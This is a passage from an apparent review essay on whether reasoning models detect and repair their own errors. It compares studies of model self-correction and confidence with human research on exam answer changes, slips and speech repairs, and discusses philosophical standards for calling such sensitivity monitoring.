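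These proportions may be very different in stronger models. In Yeadon and colleagues' main study, eight models looked for the first false step in physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the reference answer, they identified the exact step in only 26% of the faulty solutions on average. They were checking other models' work, and the best did much better than average at telling faulty solutions from sound ones. But the result suggests that faults in recent models' reasoning aren't easy to locate either.

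### Repeating a mistake after explaining it

If a model understands why its first attempt failed, its next attempt should at least avoid the same failure. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested this in *Illusions of reflection* by having eight models, five of them reasoning models, write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question on the test has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

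The models had to write or find suitable questions without copying any from the test. Only 59 of the 256 first attempts were valid. The models then explained each failure and wrote themselves advice in the form of keywords, an explanation or instructions. They tried again with each kind of advice and once without any.

When a second attempt also failed, it failed in the same way 85.4% of the time, but a few kinds of failure were so common that random draws from the same mix would have matched 74.7% of the time. Comparing attempts with and without a diagnosis is more direct. The repeat rate was 88.8% for plain retries and between 83.6% and 84.7% with the three kinds of advice, and the differences weren't statistically reliable. Writing a diagnosis therefore did little, if anything, to prevent the same failure.

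The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but it couldn't have fallen, because the models replaced only the questions that had failed. By those figures, about 27% of second attempts succeeded, not much more than the 23% of first attempts. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having another chance. That seems right, although the written explanation did somewhat better on average than the other approaches.

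They also report that reasoning models gained less from reflection than the other models. Their table of results for each model contradicts this, since both groups gained about 21.6 percentage points on average.

The experiment didn't score the diagnoses. A model could correctly diagnose that it had copied a known puzzle, then fail to fix the fault by copying another. In one case, though, the diagnosis was clearly wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini chose a puzzle about lily pads that double in area every day and wrote that it wasn't part of the test, although it is a standard item. On the second attempt, the model justified the same choice and used the puzzle again.

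### Explanations written after the answer is known

A model that has just learned the right answer can easily write a convincing account of its mistake. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a case study from October 2026, Brianne Lee gave six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness?" and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

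DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model. It used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, while the other five models together did so in 51 of 489. Yet when it saw the answers without any background information, it was the least accurate, with 23% of its matches correct (guessing would give 33%), and the most confident, at 88% on average.

This contrast is weaker than it looks. Each session was separate, so DeepSeek V4 could not apply what it had written. A model that made fewer mistakes also had fewer to explain. GPT-4o is a better comparison, because it was almost as inaccurate (25%) but used such a word in only 2 of 114 explanations. The two models made similar mistakes but described them very differently, so how much a model criticizes itself seems to depend heavily on its style.

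Another part of the case study works as a rough repair test. In some sessions, the prompt reminded the model that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, but DeepSeek V4's went from 23% to 18%, which could be chance. If DeepSeek V4's only fault had been to overlook this point, the reminder should have helped. Some of its explanations named other stereotypes, such as the idea that enthusiasm for sport is adolescent. We can't tell from the study how often such diagnoses are right, because it used just three texts and a word search instead of a careful reading of the explanations.

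Yeadon and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models can invent a fault to fit what they have been told. They gave seven models sound physics solutions along with a wrong answer that the prompt described as correct. The models raised 199 new objections to solutions that the same models had accepted when they saw the true answer. In 82.9% of these objections, the model blamed a step in the reasoning and not just the conclusion. The models were judging other models' work, but the same thing could happen when a user tells a model that its right answer is wrong. A specific diagnosis doesn't necessarily mean that the model has found a real error.

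### Corrections without a diagnosis

Models also correct mistakes without mentioning them. Phan and colleagues often saw this after planted errors. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for it in the unedited solutions of five conventional models.

In one example, Bernadette wants to reach a film premiere 5 minutes before Wayne. Her drive takes 16 minutes and his takes 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes that she must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives, then 21 minutes before he arrives, and never comments on the change. Its final answer, that she should leave 17 minutes before he leaves, is correct. In another example, GPT-4o writes *y* = 2 × *y* and later uses *y* = 2 × 70, which looks more like a slip in notation than a mistake in reasoning.

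Such cases were rare, making up at most 0.12% of the correct responses on GSM8K and between 0.2% and 2.1% on harder mathematics and physics questions. Another language model identified them, and some of its choices are debatable. Arcuschin and colleagues now describe this finding as a negative result, because the models had probably seen many of the questions in training, and a model that remembers the answer can reach it despite a wrong step. The search also didn't include any reasoning models, so we can't infer from these rates how often they do this.

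Whether a model acknowledges a correction also depends on the prompt. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) planted wrong numbers in solutions by three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. When the prompt told Llama 3 to notice and fix mistakes, it acknowledged more of its corrections and made fewer silent ones, but the total number of errors it recovered from did not detectably change. The instruction seems to have changed what the model wrote about its corrections more than its ability to make them.

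Models didn't always acknowledge an error more often when it was more obvious. When the planted number was off by 101 instead of 1, all three models recovered more often. GPT-4 acknowledged more of these corrections, but Claude 3 Opus's increase came entirely from corrections it didn't mention. Counting only the errors a model mentions would therefore have missed Claude's improvement.

### What a faithful diagnosis would add

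An accurate diagnosis is much harder to produce by luck than a right answer. If a trace has ten steps and there are four possible kinds of fault, a random guess gets both the step and the kind right one time in 40, whereas blind re-answering can repair a large share of wrong answers. Accurate diagnoses could therefore show that a model is sensitive to its errors when repair rates can't, including when it finds the fault but fails to fix it.

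To use diagnoses in this way, researchers would also have to ask for them when the answer is right, because a model that finds a fault in every solution will sometimes name a real one. In the pencil problem, the model correctly names the faulty product, but only after it has two different totals to compare, so the diagnosis doesn't show what made the model stop and check.

A diagnosis can also be accurate without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what led to the revision. Researchers could test for faithfulness by editing the diagnosis before the model continues. In the muffin problem, they could take traces in which the model correctly writes that it misread "2 trays" and change this to say that it multiplied wrongly. If the model still reached 156 just as often, the stated diagnosis probably wasn't guiding the revision.

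If stated diagnoses turn out to be unreliable, the other evidence of error sensitivity still holds. For example, Kou and colleagues found that "wait" became more likely when they planted errors, and that result doesn't depend on what the model wrote next. But someone reading a single trace has nothing to compare it with, and would do better to check the revised step against the question than to trust the model's account of what went wrong.

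## How often people catch and repair their own errors

On balance, DeepSeek-R1-0528 corrected about one in seven of its wrong first answers on Kang and colleagues' mathematics tests. That rate is easier to interpret when compared with people's. Psychologists have studied how often people change exam answers, rethink puzzles, and correct slips of the hand or tongue. They found that people catch nearly nine in ten errors of some kinds but correct barely one in ten of others.

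### Changed answers in exams

Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues tested the common advice that students should stick with their first answer on a multiple-choice test, using the midterm exams of 1,561 psychology students at the University of Illinois. Coders looked for signs of changed answers and found 3,291, or about two per student. Of these changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another.

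*Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005) also reports that virtually every study of answer changing has found that most changes go from wrong to right. In 1984, Benjamin and colleagues reviewed 33 studies from seven decades. According to the blog post *Multiple-Choice Tests*, none found that people lowered their scores by changing answers.

The Illinois percentages are shares of the changes, not repair and spoil rates, which also depend on how many answers the students kept. Suppose the exam had 50 questions and 75% of the students' first answers were right (both figures are invented). The students would then have repaired only about 9% of their wrong answers and spoiled about 1.4% of their right ones, even though they repaired about twice as many answers as they spoiled.

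A two-to-one ratio doesn't necessarily mean careful revision either. The smallest model in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study had a similar ratio in mathematics, yet it changed nearly a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones.

The students did better than blind re-answering would, but they chose which answers to revisit. A student might return to a question because a later one jogged their memory, or because they had marked the wrong box. The results support changing an answer when there is a reason to doubt it, but they don't show that students would gain from reconsidering every answer, as many experiments ask models to do.

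About three in four students nevertheless believe that changing answers lowers their scores. In a survey of teaching staff at Texas A&M University, 55% agreed, and only 16% thought that changing answers helps. Wirtz and colleagues trace this belief to regret. A student who changes a right answer to a wrong one feels that they had the mark and gave it up. Keeping a wrong answer loses the same mark but is less frustrating, so it is easier to forget.

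They tested this explanation by giving people difficult questions from American admissions tests. When participants were unsure, they could mark two answers and say which had come to mind first. They were wrong more often when they stuck with the first answer than when they switched, but they remembered the opposite. In another experiment, participants saw a quiz contestant who repeatedly either kept or changed their first answer. Both strategies produced the same number of right answers, yet participants remembered keeping the first answer as more helpful.

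### Quick answers and second thoughts

Two-response experiments make people reconsider every answer instead of letting them choose whether to. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to answer. Psychologists use the method to test a common version of dual-process theory, which holds that people start with a fast, intuitive answer and sometimes correct it after thinking more slowly.

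In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) ran four such experiments online with 419 adults in total. To keep first answers intuitive, they only told people to answer quickly in one experiment. In the other three, they imposed a three-second deadline, made participants memorise a pattern of dots at the same time, or did both.

Half of the problems were misleading. In one type, a study includes 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and participants learn that a randomly chosen person is "strong". The description suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour an engineer, because being strong would have to be 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers to make the two equally likely. The other type is a syllogism with a believable conclusion that doesn't follow, or an unbelievable one that does. For example, "All flowers need water" and "Roses need water" don't imply that roses are flowers.

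In the other half, the intuitive answer was also the logical one. Since every problem had two options, changing a wrong answer always corrected it. The rates below follow from the paper's answer counts.

| Problems | First answers right | Final answers right | Repair rate | Spoil rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes, misleading | 33.2% | 40.1% | 15.1% | 9.7% | 0.27 |
| Syllogisms, misleading | 45.9% | 48.3% | 11.0% | 7.8% | 0.19 |
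| Group sizes, not misleading | 92.0% | 94.5% | 55.4% | 2.1% | 2.17 |
| Syllogisms, not misleading | 77.2% | 77.8% | 21.2% | 5.6% | 0.79 |

On the misleading problems, people kept most of their wrong answers even with unlimited time. When their final answer was right, it was usually the one they had given at the start. This was true of 74.8% of the right final answers on problems about group sizes and 87.6% on syllogisms. Bago and De Neys conclude that sound reasoning is often fast and intuitive, and doesn't always require correcting a tempting mistake.

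Some of those right first answers to the misleading syllogisms were probably lucky guesses, since people got 23% of the syllogisms wrong at first even when intuition and logic agreed. Guessing can't explain everything, because people who only guessed would do equally well on both kinds of syllogism.

The share of correct final answers that were already correct before revision is also a poor measure of self-correction. If a person answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and then fixes all 10 mistakes, that share is 90%, even though the repair rate (the share of errors fixed) is 100%.

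On the group-size problems, the same people, answering in the same format, repaired 55% of their errors when nothing in the problem misled them but only 15% when something did. Many errors on the easier problems were probably slips, such as clicking the wrong option in a hurry. A second look would reveal these, but people who reread a misleading problem encounter the same misleading cue again.

People made more repairs than spoils, but they also had more time for the second answer, and a fresh group with unlimited time might have done just as well. On the syllogisms that weren't misleading, they made 72 repairs and 64 spoils, a negligible gain. Answering again without any sense of whether the first answer was wrong could therefore be enough to produce the *d*′ of 0.79 on those syllogisms.

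Confidence seems to matter for people's revisions much as it does for models'. Participants were very confident in the answers they kept, whether right or wrong. They were less confident from the start in the answers they later changed, and they spent longer reconsidering them. They tended to leave their confident errors alone, as a model does if it backtracks only when it is unsure.

Bago and De Neys also cite studies in which people who fall for a misleading problem still take longer and feel less sure than they do on a straightforward one. Other researchers dispute that evidence. If it is correct, people too can sense that something is wrong without correcting it.

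*Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* extended the method to the Stroop and Flanker tasks, in which people have to ignore distracting information, such as the meaning of a colour word when naming the colour of its ink. In these tasks too, people who gave the right final answer had often been right from the start.

### Errors in statistical calculations

Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, asked people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. The participants made 56 errors and detected 25 of them, or 45%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about a third to nearly 60%.

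About half of the detected errors were computational. This would suggest that people notice arithmetic mistakes more easily than faulty methods only if fewer than half of all 56 errors were computational. If half were, people detected both kinds about equally well.

Participants most often noticed an error because a calculation produced an extreme value. Checking for extreme values doesn't require repeating the work, but it can't catch an error that leads to a plausible number. In the pencil problem, an answer of 2,480 pencils would look odd because the school bought only 17 boxes, but 248 looks as plausible as the right answer, 258.

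The researchers also instructed participants to check each part of their solution in various ways, which led them to eliminate nine errors. If participants had missed all nine before, the total would rise to 34 of 56, or 61%. They might have eliminated more, but they tended to check routinely or without much elaboration. Models' re-checks have a similar weakness when they repeat the original calculation. Participants did not detect errors by repeating a solution unless the instructions prompted them to check.

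### Slips of the hand and eye

People are much better at correcting simple actions. Rabbitt (1966) had people respond quickly to a stream of signals, with a choice of four or ten responses. They corrected errors 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than they made equivalent correct responses. This suggests that they already had the right response partly prepared, since starting again from the signal would presumably take at least as long as usual.

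*Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review, explains how people could notice their own errors. A person responds before taking in all the available information, and the rest arrives a moment later and favours a different response. Rabbitt compared this to a committee that announces a result before counting the last votes. Consistent with this, people notice fewer errors when the signal appears only briefly or when the next signal follows too soon.

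People can make such corrections without discovering anything new about the problem. The explanation therefore works less well for a misleading syllogism, where more of the same thinking may only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

Detection rates can vary a lot even within one fast task. Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, showed 21 people two pictures at a time and asked them to choose one of four targets, such as a blue ball or a green ice cream. If a picture matched a target in both colour and type, they had to choose that target. Otherwise, they had to choose the target whose colour and type were both absent from the pictures. After each choice, they said whether they thought it was correct.

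Participants chose wrongly in 18.3% of trials and recognised 69.1% of these errors. They also recognised 98.2% of their correct choices as correct. They noticed 87.1% of their errors when the correct target was the one absent from the pictures, but only 48.7% when it was the matching one.

Niessen and colleagues describe the 48.7% as chance level, which is misleading. Participants missed half of their errors, but they could still tell errors from correct choices. Someone guessing whether each choice was right would doubt about half of their correct choices too, whereas participants doubted only 0.9% of theirs on those trials. That gives a *d*′ of roughly 2.3, compared with 3.0 for the other rule.

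One possible reason for the difference is that people overlooked the matching picture and then applied the other rule correctly, so nothing in their later reasoning would have seemed wrong. Similarly, a model can misread a question and then confirm that its arithmetic is right.

A second group of 20 people detected errors at almost the same rate for both rules. Their overall rate was 76.3% when most trials called for the absent target and 63.5% when most called for the matching one. A single figure for how often people notice their errors therefore depends partly on the mix of trials.

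People can also correct errors without knowing that they made them. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* included a test in which 14 people had to look away from a signal. They looked towards it in 27.5% of trials. They noticed about half of these errors but immediately corrected 74.8% of them by looking to the correct place.

Participants corrected 93.1% of the errors they didn't notice but only 63.5% of those they did. Perhaps people are less likely to notice an error they correct quickly. Counting only the errors that participants reported would have greatly underestimated how many they corrected. The same problem arises when a model replaces a wrong number without mentioning the error.

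### Repairs in speech

Speech is a closer parallel to a reasoning trace because people produce it one word at a time, can't erase what they have said, and often correct themselves aloud. In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) recorded 53 Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots. They made 959 repairs in 2,809 descriptions. One speaker made a single repair and another made 49.

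Because the patterns were known, Levelt could also find the errors that speakers left uncorrected. Speakers used the wrong colour name 472 times and corrected it 218 times, or 46%. Levelt treats this repair rate as an estimate of how often speakers noticed their errors, but some may have noticed a wrong colour name and decided not to correct it. Others may have misperceived the dot, so that the word they said was the one they meant.

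The rate also depended on where the error occurred. Speakers corrected about 57% of wrong colour names at the end of a phrase but only about 15% of those furthest from the end. The type of mistake was the same, so the difficulty of recognising a wrong colour can't explain the gap. Levelt suggests that speakers pay more attention to their speech as they finish a phrase.

Many repairs didn't correct an error. Levelt classified 399 repairs as corrections of errors and 290 as changes to wording that was accurate but not quite appropriate, such as replacing "a blue spot" with the more precise "a blue disc". In most of the remaining repairs, the speaker only hesitated or repeated a word, so it's hard to tell what the trouble was.

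### What people and models have in common

Two-response experiments can be compared with Kang and colleagues' study because both track the change from a first answer to a final one. For people, net repairs equaled 10% of wrong first answers on the misleading group-size problems and 4% on the misleading syllogisms. On the problems that weren't misleading, the figures were 31% and 2%. The eight models' figures, averaged over five mathematics tests, ranged from 7% to 19%.

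The overlap suggests that models aren't unusual in leaving most of their wrong first answers uncorrected. It doesn't show that people and models are equally good at checking, because people had only seconds to think before their first answer, while the models often wrote thousands of tokens. A closer comparison would make a model answer immediately and then let it reason. For the re-checks that Kang and colleagues studied, the better human comparison is a student who works through an exam question and later returns to it, but the Illinois study doesn't report how many first answers were wrong.

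If we leave out the unclear cases, about 42% of the speakers' repairs in Levelt's study replaced wording that wasn't wrong. Of the corrected steps that Lee and colleagues found in models' reasoning traces, 64% replaced a step that wasn't wrong, though a sentence about coloured dots is much easier to judge than a step in a difficult proof.

The human baseline for self-correction therefore depends on the task. For many kinds of slips, people already know the right response and usually correct themselves almost at once. They correct misunderstandings much less often, at least on problems designed to mislead. A model that corrects 15% of its errors would compare poorly with people who click the wrong button, but not with people who fall for a misleading question.

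### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison between people and models would have to use the same questions, since changing a few numbers raised people's repair rate from 15% to 55%. It would also have to count the same event. In Niessen and colleagues' task, people noticed 69% of their errors. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 7B wrote "wait" after a similar share of Kou and colleagues' planted errors (74%), but the model had to express doubt without being asked, whereas people had to judge every choice they made. The model also doubted correct work far more often than people did.

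People and models would also need the same freedom to choose what to revisit. Suppose a student gets 80 of 100 questions right, then returns to ten of the questions and changes four answers, three from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The student has repaired 15% of their wrong answers and spoiled about 1% of their right ones. A model that has to reconsider all 100 answers has 80 chances to spoil a right answer, while the student has at most ten. Researchers could either let both choose what to revisit or make both reconsider every answer.

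People and models could answer the same set of ordinary and misleading questions, with no limit on time or tokens for their first answers, and then revise any of them. The researchers would record every answer, including the unrevised ones, and compare the revisions with those of a second group that had to reconsider every answer. The control would be fresh attempts of the same total length by new people and new runs of the model.

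## How much error sensitivity would count as monitoring

Under one of the rules in Niessen and colleagues' experiment, people missed about half of their errors, but they still noticed far more than they would have by guessing. Whether they were monitoring their work depends on how much sensitivity to errors counts as monitoring. The definition suggested earlier, sensitivity to one's own errors that guides what one does next, doesn't set a threshold.

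Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring (assessing one's own thinking) and control (acting on the assessment). In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no clear definition of the term for language models, and some researchers use it for almost any reflection on an output. One definition requires only that a model evaluate its competence from its internal representations. Another requires visible changes of strategy, without which performance would suffer. A model with a good internal error signal that never affects its answers might meet the first definition but would fail the second.

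### Six possible standards

Each of these standards has something to recommend it:

- Better than chance: the model doubts or changes wrong work more often than right work. This is how we usually judge whether a device responds to something at all.
- Better than blind re-answering: the model's revisions do more than a second attempt would. Since a model that never judges its first answer can still change wrong answers more often than right ones, beating chance may not involve any judgment.
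- Better than simple cues: the model's doubts depend on more than the difficulty of the question or the length of the trace. Monitoring one's own work should depend on the work.
- A net gain in accuracy: revision corrects more answers than it spoils. Users care about this, and researchers can measure it easily.
- A stated detection rate: for example, the model catches at least half of its errors and doubts at most 10% of its correct work. A reader could use these rates to decide how far to trust an answer that the model left alone.
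- As good as people: the idea of monitoring comes from the study of people, so it would be odd to deny it to a model that catches its errors as often as they do.

The standards can't be ranked from easy to hard. A model can gain accuracy while catching very few of its errors, and a model that catches most of them may gain no accuracy because it can't fix them.

### Sensitivity and readiness to revise

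Signal detection theory explains why a good judge of errors may correct very few of them. As described earlier, *d*′ measures how well a model separates wrong answers from right ones. A second number, the criterion, measures how much doubt the model needs before it acts:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

A high *c* means that the model is cautious about revising. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. The first has a *d*′ of 2 but is so cautious that it changes only 0.1% of its right answers (about one) and about 14% of its wrong ones (28). The second has a *d*′ of only 0.5 but changes 60% of its right answers (480) and 77% of its wrong ones (about 155).

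The cautious model is far better at distinguishing its errors from its correct answers, but it would rank below the other model if they were judged only by the share of errors caught. If *d*′ were the only standard, however, a model could pass while leaving 172 of its 200 errors unrevised.

Readiness is also easier to change than sensitivity. Servajean and Servajean gave three models two-way tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and warned them in some prompts that one answer carried a high risk. GPT-5's criterion moved away from the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other two models' criteria usually did too. But *d*′ on the task clearly changed in only 4 of 27 comparisons. This experiment measured first answers, not revisions, but "Are you sure?" had a similar effect on revisions in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

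Training can change both how readily a model writes "wait" and how well it distinguishes faulty openings from sound ones. In Kou and colleagues' planted-error test, OLMo-3 7B wrote "wait" more readily overall after reinforcement learning, but it also distinguished the two kinds of opening better. Its rates of writing "wait" give a *d*′ of 0.77 before reinforcement learning and 1.30 afterwards.

### How much of the available information a model uses

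A model that is good at a task has more information for judging its own answers. Psychologists account for this with a measure called meta-*d*′. Suppose a model sorts sentences into positive and negative with a *d*′ of 2, then rates its confidence in each answer. An ideal judge would base each rating on all the evidence behind the answer. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal judge would need on the sorting task to produce the model's pattern of confidence ratings. If meta-*d*′ is 1.4, its ratio to *d*′ is 0.7, so the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's skill allows.

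In Servajean and Servajean's tests of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium, this ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. It sometimes led to the opposite conclusion from a simpler measure. For example, DeepSeek's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on the positive-or-negative task than Mistral's did on a task of telling speech from writing. But DeepSeek was also much better at its task, and Mistral's ratio was higher.

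The ratio can exceed 1 if new information arrives between the answer and the rating. A reasoning model collects such information when it multiplies 17 by 24 a second way, so a ratio above 1 after a check would suggest that the check added information.

However, the measure needs a task with two possible answers, and most questions that reasoning models answer have more than two. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that open-ended questions provide no separate *d*′ to compare with meta-*d*′. If researchers calculate both from the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, the ratio of the two is near 1 for any model.

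This may affect the ratios of 0.62 to 0.92 that *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports for six models on multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Its formulas calculate both meta-*d*′ and *d*′ from confidence in right and wrong answers. Dividing each model's average meta-*d*′ by its ratio implies a *d*′ of about 1.9 to 2.0 for every model, although accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. The ratios therefore probably don't correct for skill. Every model also had a higher ratio when asked for confidence on a scale of 0 to 20 instead of the usual 0 to 100.

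Cacioli uses a different measure for open-ended questions:

efficiency = information that confidence provides about correctness / total uncertainty about correctness

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether each answer is right. If the model is confident in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, knowing whether it is confident removes 0.28 bits of that uncertainty, so the efficiency is 0.28. If it is confident equally often in right and wrong answers, the efficiency is zero.

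Cacioli tested four conventional models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of randomness, producing 224,000 answers. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. To estimate chance performance, Cacioli shuffled the confidence scores among the answers 2,000 times. The real scores beat the shuffled ones for all four models, but efficiency on one set of questions ranged from 0.151 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.300 for the base version of Llama 3 8B.

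The difference affects how much a model's accuracy improves when it answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident. Llama's accuracy rises from 47.8% to 74.0%. Gemma's rises from 62.7% to 80.1%, a smaller gain from a higher starting point.

But beating a shuffled baseline meets only the weakest of the six standards. Each model answered each question once per setting, so its confidence might reflect only which questions were hard. Cacioli's measure also ranked the models in the same order as AUROC did, so it isn't clear that the correction for uncertainty mattered here.

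The rankings also depended on how answers were scored. Earlier versions of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli later found that the scoring program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. After the correction, Mistral 7B fell from first place to third, and the reported pattern largely disappeared.

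### The case for a low standard

Suppose a smoke alarm sounds in 30% of fires and on 1% of nights without one. It misses most fires, so nobody should rely on it, but it clearly responds to smoke (*d*′ is about 1.8). By the same reasoning, a model that catches a minority of its errors is still monitoring them, though badly.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that a thing's function depends on its history. Roughly, a heart is for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helps explain why the present one exists. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, and a can opener that won't open any can is still a can opener. Bigelow and Pargetter point out in *Functions* that most bees never use their stings. If something can have a function it never performs, it can surely have one it usually fails to perform.

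In reasoning models, "wait" may have survived training because it led to corrections. But DeepSeek's training also rewarded useless "waits" in successful traces, and models can pick up the word from their training text. The people who wrote that text may have used "wait" when they caught mistakes, and the models' "wait" could inherit a function from that use.

This argument supports less than it seems to, because Millikan distinguishes having a function from functioning as something. A broken can opener still has the function of opening cans. Likewise, a model might have a mechanism that training shaped to catch errors but that no longer catches them, and we wouldn't say that the model was monitoring. Millikan also accepts that an exact copy of a person, formed by accident, would have a "heart" with no function. If monitoring depended on history, two models with identical weights could differ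 in whether they monitored their work, and no test of their behaviour could tell them apart.

Another argument for a low standard is that even a weak signal can carry information about errors. In the statistical sense that Cacioli uses, a signal does so if errors are even slightly more or less likely when it is present, so *d*′ only has to differ from zero. Philosophers have often asked for more. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* groups Fred Dretske with those who explain representation through physical correlation, using ideas related to information theory. But Dretske held that a signal carries the information that a step is wrong only if, given the signal, the step is certain to be wrong, a condition that no "wait" studied so far comes close to meeting.

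Correlation alone also makes it hard to say when a detector has made a mistake. Suppose a smoke alarm responds to both fires and burnt toast. If its signal means whatever sets it off, it means "fire or toast" and is never wrong. *Teleological Functionalism*, a dissertation on this problem, considers a solution based on function. If the alarm's function is to detect fires, then its response to toast is a false alarm. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, likewise lists the ability to explain error and unreliable representation as a strength of function-based theories.

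The same problem arises if a model writes "wait" after both mistakes and unfamiliar but correct steps. We can call a "wait" after a correct step a false alarm only if we have already decided that the word is for catching mistakes. The low standard therefore needs the argument from information to show that the model now responds to its errors, and the argument from function to explain why we should score that response as detecting errors rather than unfamiliar text.

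### The case for a high standard

A low standard is a problem because a weak link between revisions and errors is easy to produce. Suppose that, in the earlier set of 1,000 two-option questions, of which the model gets 700 right at first, it blindly re-answers only the 500 hard ones, which it gets right half the time. It then changes 125 of its 300 wrong answers (42%) to right ones and 125 of its 700 right answers (18%) to wrong ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.71.

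A model that is 70% accurate and chooses which answers to redo only by recognising hard questions would easily pass the better-than-chance standard without ever checking its answers. However well it judged difficulty, its expected accuracy would stay at 70% unless its second attempts were better than its first.

*Internal perspectivalism* (Winning, 2020) quotes Alvin Goldman's theory that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliably the process behind it produces true beliefs. If we treat "wait" as a claim that the last step is wrong, it can be very unreliable. In the earlier calculation from Kou and colleagues' rates, only about 13% of the "waits" followed a wrong step, so a reader who rejected every step followed by "wait" would usually be mistaken.

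A reasoning model's "wait" can be a reason to check an answer rather than a claim that the answer is wrong. Frequent false alarms do little harm if the check is accurate and takes little compute. It makes more sense to require high reliability when the model replaces an answer than when it rechecks one.

Defenders of a low standard could also object that all monitoring relies on cues. Cacioli's confidence score partly measures how fluent an answer is, and Cacioli argues that such a signal can count as monitoring even if no separate system observes the model's thinking. Researchers who study metacognition in animals make a similar assumption.

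That seems reasonable, but not all cues are equal. A model that hesitates after writing 58, but would not have hesitated after 68, is responding to this attempt, whereas one that hesitates on every long multiplication is responding to the question. A person who double-checks all their long multiplications is being careful, and may catch more errors than someone who waits for a reason to check, but they haven't noticed anything about their own work.

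### Applying the standards

The table applies the six standards to five findings from earlier sections:

- Comments on steps: three reasoning models rejected wrong steps more readily than right ones, according to Lee and colleagues.
- Error probe: Yuan and colleagues predicted whether solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, a conventional model, were wrong.
- Later answers: Kang and colleagues compared the first and final answers in traces by eight open-weight reasoning models.
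- Planted errors: Kou and colleagues tested whether OLMo-3 7B wrote "wait" after a planted arithmetic error, here after reinforcement learning.
- SCoRe: Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to revise its answers to mathematics problems.

The detection rate is the one suggested above, at least half of errors caught and at most 10% of correct work doubted.

| Standard | Comments on steps | Error probe | Later answers | Planted errors | SCoRe |
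|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Better than blind re-answering | Not measured | Not measured | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Better than simple cues | Not measured | Pass in three models, fail in two | Not measured | Pass | Not measured |
| Net gain in accuracy | Not measured | Fail | Pass | Not measured | Pass |
| Stated detection rate | Not measured | Pass | Not measured | Fail | Not measured |
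| As good as people | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The probe's AUROC of 0.95 meets the detection standard because it corresponds to catching about 85% of wrong solutions at a 10% false-alarm rate, if the scores follow bell curves. But this result measures the researchers' classifier rather than the model's own monitoring. When the researchers asked the model to revise every answer, its accuracy fell by 3 points, and using the probe to choose between attempts gave no net gain.

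The probe's mark for simple cues comes from the earlier comparison of attempts at the same problem in five models. Two of the five failed, including the only reasoning model, which had a very small sample. The probe also predicted errors better than agreement among five fresh answers, which had an AUROC of 0.82. This is encouraging, but it compares two ways of predicting errors, not a revision with a fresh attempt.

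The planted-error result meets the re-answering and cue standards because the two openings differed only in the error. A model that restarted without judging its work, or responded only to the problem's difficulty or length, would write "wait" equally often after both. The test doesn't rule out that the model was responding to improbable text. The result fails the detection standard because the model doubted 25.4% of the correct openings. With the same *d*′ and a more cautious criterion, the model would have caught just over half of the errors at a 10% false-alarm rate, barely meeting the standard.

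The later answers and SCoRe pass the re-answering standard because in both cases the models corrected more answers than they spoiled, which blind re-answering wouldn't do on average. The margin for the later answers is small, and errors in extracting first answers may account for some of it. Neither result shows whether the models detected their errors, since the extra working may have improved the answers.

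The bottom row is empty because none of these studies gave people the same questions under the same conditions as the models. The repair rates of people and models in the previous section overlap, but that comparison is too loose to count as a pass.

### Objections to drawing a line

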